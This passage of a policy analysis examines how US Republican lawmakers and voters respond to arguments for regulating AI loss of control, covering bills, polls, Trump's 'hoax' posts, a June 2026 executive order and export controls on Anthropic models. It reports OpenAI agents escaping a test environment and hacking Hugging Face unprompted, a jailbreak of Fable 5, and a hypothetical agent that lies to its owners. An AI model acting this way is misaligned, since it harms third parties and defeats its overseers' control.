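| AI Kill Switch Act | Report due by mid-June, unless training counts as testing | Report due August 4, unless the testing exclusion applies |
| FRONTIER Act | Report due within three days, if this counts as loss of control | Report due July 23, if this counts as loss of control |

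OpenAI publicly disclosed the hack on July 21, so none of the bills would have made the news public any sooner. But any of them might have led OpenAI to tell the government about the warning signs weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Someone at OpenAI would have had to recognize the signs as reportable, but a legal duty to report might have given the team that noticed them a reason to tell someone more senior.

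### What the bill's Republicans said

Neither Jay Obernolte nor Scott Franklin of Florida mentioned AI escaping control in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Franklin liked that it covered only a handful of companies and spared smaller ones "unnecessary federal red tape".

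Erin Houchin of Indiana said that "just this week" an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch". She wanted companies to disclose such incidents, and added that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". She came closer than Moran, Obernolte or Franklin to the argument that advocates had been making to Republicans, because she connected an AI escaping without being told to with America's need to beat its rivals. But she began with the hack, and it's hard to know whether she would have mentioned escaping AI a week earlier.

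The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It names loss of control here too, among the incidents that states could no longer require developers to report. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the main targets are frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and set rules for their own agencies. A Republican could support the bill mainly to override Democratic states' laws, without caring much about its provisions on loss of control.

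### The Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer outline

Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants to leave states much more freedom. On November 19, 2026, she and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, punish violations with civil penalties, and include an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could pass stronger laws.

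*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) doesn't use the phrase "loss of control" or name the agency that would hold the emergency power. But Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", so she plainly had loss of control in mind. Beyer cited recent AI incidents and expert warnings.

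Maloy gave different reasons. She said the companies building the most powerful systems "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. She also said the bill would bring in outsiders to check their work and leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". She mentioned neither national security nor rogue AI. Her case rests on corporate responsibility and states' rights, which a conservative can support for reasons unrelated to China.

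The sponsors were still asking experts and committees for advice on the text when they released the outline. That Congress had about six weeks left, so they would almost certainly have to introduce the bill in the next one.

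## Do Republican voters respond to the security argument?

Large majorities of Republican voters want AI to stay under human control, but nobody has shown that the security argument is the reason. Most of the evidence comes from opinion polls, which measure how many Republicans hold a view but not what persuaded them. Some pollsters have made people choose between safety and beating China, which better shows how firmly they hold the view. To test whether an argument works, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear different arguments and then compare their answers. It seems that nobody has published such an experiment on loss of control as a security threat.

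### Easy questions, big majorities

The AI Policy Institute, whose director founded the lobbying group that Beall heads, surveyed 1,007 likely voters, about 339 of them Republicans, on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 82 percent of the Republicans agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Eighty-three percent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems.

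These statements were easy to agree with. The first combines a claim that the risk is serious with a demand for action, and includes no reason to disagree with either. Someone who doubted the danger but thought Congress should look into it had to accept or reject the claim and the demand together.

Support was lower when the institute included the critics' case. Sixty-five percent of Republicans favored government tests for "national security risks" such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The next question described a formal safety review and compared AI to products that affect public safety, and 66 percent of Republicans favored that. Among Democrats, 64 percent favored the safety review and 56 percent favored the security tests. This suggests that security language did not raise support among Republicans and lowered it somewhat among Democrats, but the evidence is weak because the two proposals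 also differed in other ways.

Trump's name may matter more than the word "security". In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted on May 8–10, 77 percent of 750 Republican voters supported a plan to test AI for national security risks before release, described as one Trump was considering. Support was 12 points lower a month later, when the AI Policy Institute asked about much the same idea without mentioning Trump and included the arguments against it.

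In the same May poll, 89 percent agreed there should be safeguards to prevent "uncontrolled AI agents" from undermining the financial system or the economy. This is probably the closest a pollster has come to asking Republicans about loss of control as a threat to the nation. But the question attributed the idea to Trump, citing a Fox News interview, so some Republicans may simply have been agreeing with him. In a question that didn't mention Trump, 83 percent were concerned that adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit AI.

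Independent pollsters also find broad support for human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24–28. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and Republicans and Democrats answered similarly. At least on this issue, advocates don't seem to have exaggerated public support by much.

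Other questions were worded less carefully. One in the May poll set former White House AI adviser David Sacks's line about letting the private sector "cook" against Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to keep things safe. Respondents preferred Bessent's line by 71 percent to 12, but Sacks's slogan is not the strongest case for light regulation. Another question asked respondents to choose between a safety review like the one for new drugs, government approval before release, and "neither". Nine percent chose "neither", the only option for people who opposed both.

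In the AI Policy Institute's results, 62 percent of Republicans favor required over voluntary review, and 61 percent favor government-led over company-led safety standards. Both are comfortable majorities, but they contradict a chart heading in the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which claims that among Republicans "every oversight measure tested clears 65%".

The institute also used online panels that people choose to join, whereas AP-NORC recruits its panel through random sampling. But question wording seems to explain more of the variation than sampling. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 515 Republicans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The question did not describe a danger or propose a remedy, and 58 percent said too little.

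Agreement in a poll is also weak evidence of how people will vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted from May 29 to June 3. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A Republican member of Congress could reasonably conclude that most voters who want an off switch won't vote against politicians who fail to provide one.

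### When caution might help China

Republicans' answers depend a good deal on which option the pollster connects to China. In June 2024, according to TIME, the AI Policy Institute found that 75 percent of Republicans preferred taking a careful approach over being the first country to get extremely powerful AI. But in that question, being careful meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a defense hawk could choose caution on security grounds.

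Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, asked Trump voters whether they would put safety first even if China then developed AI faster. A one-page release, *Trump and AI* (2026), names no sponsor and reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. The survey asked whether people prioritized safety or innovation and didn't mention China.

| Poll | Cautious choice | Fast choice | Result |
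|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Go carefully and keep dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | Be the first country to get extremely powerful AI | 75% of Republicans cautious |
| Politico, May 2026 | Make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster | Beat China, even with fewer safeguards | MAGA Trump voters split 42–42; 54% of other Trump voters cautious |
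| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Review models before release for serious risks such as cyberattacks | Avoid new review requirements and help American companies develop AI quickly | Republicans 62–23 for caution |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety | Innovation | Republicans 73–18 for caution |

Caution loses its lead only among Trump's most committed supporters, and only when the pollster states that China might benefit. The preamble to the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 question mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, but it didn't say that a review would help them. An advocate can fairly object that Politico's question assumes a disputed point. Green-Lowe, for one, thinks a few weeks of testing wouldn't let China pull ahead. But opponents of regulation will make the same assumption in public, so Politico's result may better predict how the argument would go in a campaign.

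Other polls suggest a similar pattern. Fox News found in December 2025 that majorities in every group preferred caution, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favor pushing ahead. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were divided on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump voters in particular wanted to keep America's lead (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

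America's New Majority Project asked the same people twice how fast they wanted AI to develop. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent. This should worry anyone who hopes that talk of China will lead people to accept controls on American AI. The poll is older than the others, and the increase is among all Americans, not just Republicans. It also had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what response the pollster expected. Even so, it is direct evidence that raising the Chinese threat can increase support for faster development.

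Republicans aren't especially confident that America is ahead in AI. In a survey on June 22–28, 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 30 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican thought China was more advanced, while 17 percent thought the United States was. People who believe America is already behind have more reason to fear a delay.

Beall's answer to the China problem is an agreement with Beijing, and Republican support for one also depends on how it is described. In the May poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77 percent of Republicans supported having Trump negotiate with China and "force them to agree to American rules". In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards by only 49 percent to 33. America's New Majority Project found that 82 percent of Republicans didn't trust the Chinese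 Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. Republicans may therefore be most likely to support an agreement presented as a victory for Trump, but that would not accurately describe the mutual restraint Beall has in mind.

The word "security" doesn't always make people think of danger. According to Gallup, Republicans are among the groups most likely to expect AI to improve national security. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (July 2025) asked whether AI posed a serious threat to national security. Forty-one percent said yes, 23 percent said no and 36 percent weren't sure. Those figures cover voters of all parties, but they suggest that many people had no settled opinion for the argument to build on.

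### Jobs, children and Big Tech

If security had a special appeal, people should support testing AI for security risks more than testing it for other harms. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that signed the September coalition letter, surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov on May 7, 2026. In the results, published as *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, 88 percent of voters wanted tests for effects on national security and 87 percent for effects on children and families. Trump and Harris voters supported both about equally.

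When support is that high, one reason can't do much better than another. A better question would have made people choose between the two dangers, or say which they would pay more to prevent. But the result suggests that a Republican politician loses very little support by talking about children instead of enemies.

In the AP-NORC poll, adults were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave the same weight to competing with China, though Republicans cared more about it than Democrats did (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). One Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the article seemed to connect the fear of losing jobs with the fear of losing control of AI. He said his main worry was self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator*.

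Jobs may be a weaker argument with Trump's base. Politico found that 42 percent of MAGA Trump voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, compared with 51 percent of his other voters.

Distrust of technology companies is at least as strong as fear of misuse. In the May poll of Republicans, 82 percent agreed that Big Tech companies building powerful AI "should not be allowed to police themselves", including 52 percent who agreed strongly, while 43 percent were very concerned about misuse by adversaries and criminals. The comparison is rough because the two questions used different scales. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Institute for Family Studies, also reports how voters responded to a range of statements on AI. The two statements with the highest net agreement presented AI as a threat to working people, and one of them described it as helping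 to install "a rich and powerful elite".

In February 2025, Morning Consult asked more than 2,000 registered voters which AI problems they wanted the new administration to address, and national security concerns came first. *Voters Concerned About AI National Security Risks*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports this result. Its main example of a security concern is foreign actors using AI to harm the United States, which is misuse rather than loss of control.

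When asked to choose, the general public also worries more about misuse than about AI acting alone. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on September 30, 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. These are national figures, and Republicans might answer differently. If their views are similar, an advocate who begins with terrorists using AI will find more listeners than one who begins with runaway AI, but will then have to explain how the first threat relates to the second.

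Republicans can also disagree about a measure that is presented as a matter of national security. In a February 2026 poll for the think tank ITIF (2026), 44 percent of Republicans who knew about the government's dispute with Anthropic called penalizing the company necessary for national security, while 39 percent called it government overreach.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on religious arguments. Moran talked about stewardship when he introduced the Kill Switch Act, but there seems to be no public poll or experiment that compares how Republicans respond to religious and security messages about AI.

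### The nearest thing to a test

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing a loss-of-control message on conservatives. It held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. Participants took dial tests, turning a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a message.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped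 seeing the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

A conservative who distrusts technology executives has little reason to be moved by their warnings, but would find a break-in at a real company much harder to dismiss.

But Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear one script or the other. The second round took place on different dates, and its script had other changes, including an open acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. The hack was probably the main cause of the stronger reaction, but we can't confirm that from the focus groups, or use them to estimate how large the effect would be among Republicans in general.

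More importantly for the security argument, Engagious changed the evidence for loss of control but described the threat the same way in both versions. Both were part of a longer message that began with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy. The second version then moved to the hack, and only afterward to catastrophe. An advocate who followed this advice would start with complaints about technology companies and make the national security case later, if at all.

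In the first round, participants supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included Energy Department tests, incident reporting, a kill switch and stronger export controls on chips, which together cover the main ideas of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and of Moran's two bills. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted regulation only grudgingly and preferred the specific proposals to "more regulation" in general. Advocates may therefore be able to win conservative support for these bills without persuading anyone that AI could escape control.

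Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries would get chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that nothing would hold China back if America regulated itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Engagious also tested a script for the other side, but the claims it lists from that script are about health, food, energy, the economy and tutoring, not China. A script focused on China might have done much better with these men.

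*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports an earlier message test with 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and have trouble connecting extinction with their own lives. This is evidence against basing the security argument on extinction, but it doesn't necessarily apply to an AI that attacks the power grid, which is a security threat voters can easily picture.

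### How large would a real experiment have to be?

A good experiment would randomly assign a large number of Republicans to four groups. One group would hear that AI might escape control and attack the country, another would hear about the same danger as a case of corporate negligence, a third would hear only about terrorists using AI, and the fourth would hear nothing. Everyone would then answer the same question, such as whether the government should be able to order a company to shut down a model. If support were highest in the first group, that would be some evidence that the security framing works.

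Most existing polls include too few Republicans for this. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is at most

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*).

The margin of error for a sample of 350 Republicans is about 5 points. For the difference between two groups of that size, it is √2 times as large, or about 7 points.

Real polls usually have larger margins of error than the formula for a simple random sample gives, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. In May 2026, AP-NORC (2026) reported a margin of 5.9 points for 412 Republicans, compared with 4.8 from the formula. In February, AP-NORC (2026) reported 6.4 points for 378 Republicans, compared with 5.0. At that rate, 350 Republicans would have a margin of about 6.5 points, and two groups of 350 would have to differ by about 9 points for the difference to be statistically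 significant.

The AI Policy Institute says that Republicans are more supportive than Democrats of security measures. In its June figures, the gap between the parties was 11 points on export controls, 9 on national security testing and 6 on cybersecurity rules for developers. Only the gap on export controls is clearly too large to be chance, and that measure has the least to do with an American company losing control of its own AI.

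With about 770 Republicans in each group, an experiment would miss a real 5-point difference between two messages half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 1,600 in each group, or more than 6,000 for the four-way experiment. A smaller experiment could still show whether the security framing makes a very big difference.

### Did the hack or Trump change anyone's mind?

No pollster has published results from asking Republicans the same question before the July hack, after it, and after Trump's September posts dismissing the danger. The best available comparison is between polls by two different pollsters. On May 29–June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll of September 24–28, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said it was developing too quickly.

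Republican concern was 12 points lower in the later poll, and the gap between the parties had grown from 5 points to 22. This is consistent with Trump having reassured some of his voters while the hack and the warnings that followed alarmed Democrats. Sampling error alone probably wouldn't produce a difference that large. But the pollsters used different panels and slightly different questions, and they may have sorted independents differently, so it would be rash to conclude that Trump caused the drop.

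There is no sign of a surge in Republican concern after the hack. Among Americans generally, Quinnipiac found in September that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That question would also pick up worries about jobs and schools, so it isn't a very sensitive measure of concern about AI escaping human control. The lack of movement may have a simpler explanation, since most participants in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the hack. An incident can be very persuasive to people who learn about it and still barely affect a national poll if most people haven't heard of it.

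Not all Republican voters had followed Trump on AI. In *Trump and AI*, a poll conducted just after his posts, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy. Eighteen percent disapproved and 42 percent weren't sure. Forty-two percent thought he prioritized innovation and 28 percent thought he prioritized safety, although most Republicans put safety first themselves.

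## How have Trump and Republican leaders answered the argument?

Most Republican voters put safety ahead of speed, but most Republican leaders have answered that slowing down would itself endanger the country by letting China take the lead. In September 2026, President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Yet in June his administration had used security powers to make an American company withdraw its two most powerful models. From what people outside the government could tell, the administration was worried that the models would be used for hacking, and no official seems to have mentioned AI escaping human control.

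### The "hoax" posts

On September 13, in Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. He was reacting to warnings from the AI industry. A few days earlier, a senior Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at roughly 10 percent. Three industry leaders had also called for a slowdown, according to Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026).

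The next day Trump posted several messages on Truth Social, his social network. According to *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* (Stan, 2026), he called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also claimed that Xi Jinping, China's president, had recently promised not to obstruct AI, but didn't say where Xi had made the promise.

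In other posts that day, Trump blamed Democrats for stoking the panic and wrote of a "sick conspiracy". He then phoned the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, where the head of the chipmaker Nvidia took the call on stage. He told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump had always wanted AI to develop fast, but now saw the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety warnings as an attempt to take it from him.

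Trump denied only part of what advocates say. He rejected the idea of extinction or a robot takeover, the most extreme forms of loss of control, but he didn't say that hackers or terrorists couldn't use AI. He added that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". That doesn't answer the worry about loss of control. The government can give a company orders, but advocates fear that the company won't be able to make its AI obey, or won't know when the AI has disobeyed. OpenAI, for example, took nearly a week to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

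House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a milder reading, saying Trump meant only that people are "not all going to be dead in 10 years" (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). But the Anthropic researcher had given a one-in-ten chance, so Johnson was denying a much stronger claim than the one that caused the alarm. Someone who thinks 10 percent is far too high might still consider a 1 percent chance a good reason to test the models.

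Vice President JD Vance also backed Trump, according to Stan. That fits his Paris speech of February 2025.

### Security as a reason not to regulate

Johnson gave reporters the leadership's main argument on September 15. He said that AI companies "can self-police" and don't need the government to tell them to slow down. Roll Call reports that he said the country couldn't have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China".

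Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana agreed about China but was more open to rules. He told Fox News that it was "not unreasonable" to expect some guardrails on such an important technology, but that "if we slowdown, China will win". Trump also argued that a slowdown would give up America's lead.

Together, these remarks amount to a security argument against safety rules. On this view, America is ahead in the technology that matters most and its main rival has no intention of stopping, so a law that delays American companies would help a hostile government, whatever lawmakers intended. Someone who believes this can accept that the government must defend the country against dangerous AI and conclude that the way to do so is to build better AI first.

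Advocates had partly encouraged this reply, because telling Republicans that AI will determine which country is safe gives them a reason to want America to have it first. Dusty Johnson had drawn that conclusion at the China committee's hearing in June 2025.

Speaker Johnson's argument is a weak reply to the bills in Congress, though, because he was objecting to a moratorium and none of the main bills would impose one. Even the two House bills with emergency powers would let officials stop a model only after an incident or when a catastrophe is imminent. His argument applies much better to the general slowdown that some AI executives had just asked for.

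He also said that companies should slow down if they want to. But if a slowdown would give China the lead, it would do so whether the government or the companies chose it. Perhaps he expected that no company would slow down. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its American competitors, so its executives have a legitimate reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone.

Self-policing had a poor record by then. OpenAI had failed to act on warning signs weeks before the July hack. But even Republicans who took the danger seriously wanted the companies involved, because their employees understand the models best. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina proposed that the industry start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out its own rules. Congress could then write some of them into law, with consequences for companies that broke them. This would use the companies' knowledge without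 relying entirely on their goodwill, though they would still write the first draft of the rules.

Mark Beall has tried to use the point about America's lead to support his own case. He warned at the House roundtable in April 2026 that the country could lose its competitive edge on AI if Congress did not act on the main national security concerns, according to Carrier Management (2026). The reply suits his audience, but it leaves him arguing over which policy would keep America furthest ahead. His view that nobody can win the race to superintelligence is harder to express in those terms.

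### Who gains from the warnings?

Three Republican senators doubted that the executives meant what they said. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he had heard a lot of "what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that they wanted the government to protect them from competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, people who asked him to regulate them were really asking for less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". All three spoke to Matt Laslo for Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

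Cruz and Trump both distrusted the companies' motives, but for opposite reasons. Trump couldn't see why executives would want rules that would ruin them, whereas Cruz thought the rules would make them richer. Cruz's account makes more economic sense, because a large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a small rival can't.

The claim that incumbents want AI rules to keep out newcomers fits some proposals better than others. The Gladstone report's 2024 proposal to license every powerful model could easily have that effect. But the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't apply to a startup until it had grown very large, so they would do little to help incumbents stop one. Some supporters of regulation, including the advocacy groups behind the September coalition letter, also have no products to protect.

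Scott also made a point about sincerity. "If you have a family," he said, "you shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family." A researcher could answer that somebody else would build it anyway. Many voters would consider that a bad excuse, but a person can believe it without contradiction.

The security framing is especially likely to provoke Budd's suspicion, because it can make a warning sound like a pitch for security spending. Yet he didn't dismiss the danger. He said there was no need to slow down, because China wasn't, but that someone had to make sure the companies were "focusing their engineering effort on safety". He didn't say who, and it is hard to see how anyone outside the companies could do that without inspecting their work.

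Other Republicans thought the warnings were meant to help Democrats. Johnson said the country was "49 days out from an election" and the media was getting worked up over an invented catastrophe. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser to him at the time, has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election and to growing competition from open-source AI.

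Some of the connections are real. Ashley Hinson had asked Anthropic about its ties to the Biden administration more than a year earlier. But the election theory can't explain why Hawley introduced his bill in September 2025, or why Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced his in June 2026, before the hack. Hugging Face, the victim, also reported the break-in before OpenAI did, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the word of people with AI to sell. Questions about motive are a good reason to discount an executive's guess about extinction, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

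### The June 2026 executive order

Three and a half months before he wrote about hoaxes, Trump signed an order that treats frontier models as a security concern. He had been due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand. He said that day that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

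BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, says Trump reportedly changed his mind after Sacks raised concerns. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) mentions objections from several prominent technology executives. So the argument about America's lead had delayed a security measure inside Trump's own administration before anyone used that argument against Congress.

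Trump signed a narrower version in private on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires several departments to develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The departments must also design a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, so that organizations such as hospitals, banks and utilities could fix their software before attackers got similar tools.

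The order does not mention loss of control, misalignment or deception by AI. Hacking is the only ability that brings a model within its scope, which makes it narrower than even Romney's 2024 bill. It would not cover the supply agent that lies to its owners but wouldn't be much use to a hacker.

The order does mention AI agents once, in a section that directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This covers people who send an agent to steal data. If an agent breaks in without being told to, as OpenAI's did six weeks after the order, prosecutors would have to find someone who had used it to commit a crime.

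The administration's account confirms the narrow reading. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) discusses protecting critical systems from "exploitation and cyberattacks by adversaries". It also says the administration wants the "best and safest" technology, but only in a sentence about deploying it rapidly to defeat threats. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, supports the same reading. It describes months of reported argument inside the administration, in which the security side worried that advanced models would greatly speed up cyberattacks.

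A test of hacking skill could still happen to catch some models that are dangerous in other ways. OpenAI's research model was very good at hacking, so the National Security Agency might well have put it in the covered group. But the departments had until August 1 to design the arrangement. Even if it had been running in July, OpenAI never planned to release the model, so there would have been no release date from which to count back 30 days.

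Brendan Steinhauser argued that the government should have gone further. According to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, he said the next models would pose bigger threats "to our country" than Anthropic's Mythos model, and that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". He thus accepted the order's account of the danger and objected mainly that companies could ignore it. This was a sensible way to address an administration that cared about hacking, but it gave officials no reason to test for anything else.

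The order also moved AI testing toward the intelligence agencies. It puts the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models matter and gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. That September, Lori Trahan contrasted the order with her and Obernolte's bill, which she said would put AI safety in Commerce, "out in the open where the public can see it".

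### Why did Commerce make Anthropic withdraw two models?

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two models are built on similar technology, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including limits on discussing sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

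At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a license before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its legal basis was a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the license requirement the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

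In 2025, Lutnick complained about regulation "under the guise of national security". His letter a year later cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of talking a model out of its safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said this turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other companies' models could also find.

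In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that an unnamed senior government official accused Anthropic of handling vulnerabilities in Fable 5 recklessly and said this had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, and the official had one in making the company sound careless, but neither suggested that the models had acted on their own. A jailbroken model might meet Hawley and Blumenthal's loose definition of loss of control, since it departs from its designers' rules. But in ordinary language this is misuse, because a person sets out to make the model misbehave and then uses what it produces.

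The administration may have had other motives. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the restrictions followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The two sides' earlier quarrel may have played a part, though the timing doesn't prove it. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns. Zafar says Commerce never explained them.

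The episode is hard to reconcile with the case against regulation. Trump had stated in his order ten days earlier that it didn't authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. Lutnick didn't technically contradict this, because his power came from a different law, but he still imposed a license requirement, which kept two of America's best models off the market for 18 days. That is nearly as long as the three weeks of extra testing that Green-Lowe had tried to defend against fears that China would pull ahead. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic could keep developing new models in the meantime.

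Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company thought it had faced the kind of arbitrary decision that Leicht feared political appointees would make.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have looked for other dangers since then, because the June order classifies the process for measuring models. The government may have begun testing for loss of control after the July hack without saying so.

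### How united were Republicans?

Within days of Trump's posts, journalists gave opposite accounts of his party. *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026), on the conservative site RedState, described a "happy consensus" among Republicans. The news network MS NOW found "an unusually broad break" with the president, according to Raw Story's summary the next day. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the network that they took AI's risks seriously.

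A dozen is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and the ones who agreed to talk may have been more worried than the rest. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that views mostly followed party lines and that Republicans generally favored leaving the industry alone. Still, it is unusual for so many to contradict Trump on the record a few weeks before an election. The bluntest, Tillis, said "It's not a hoax. It's a real thing," though he was retiring and so had less to lose.

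The Republicans gave different reasons. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota pointed to public opinion, calling Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he didn't see the concerns as a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier". Hawley and Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a proper role in regulating AI.

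Of the seven members named in Raw Story's summary, only John Kennedy of Louisiana clearly described loss of control. He spoke of a "Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". Kennedy had his own bill that would have required a kill switch, but Lower reported that opposition in the Senate had stalled it. All seven disagreed with Trump, but none of them used the national security framing that advocates had recommended, at least in the remarks that Raw Story quotes.

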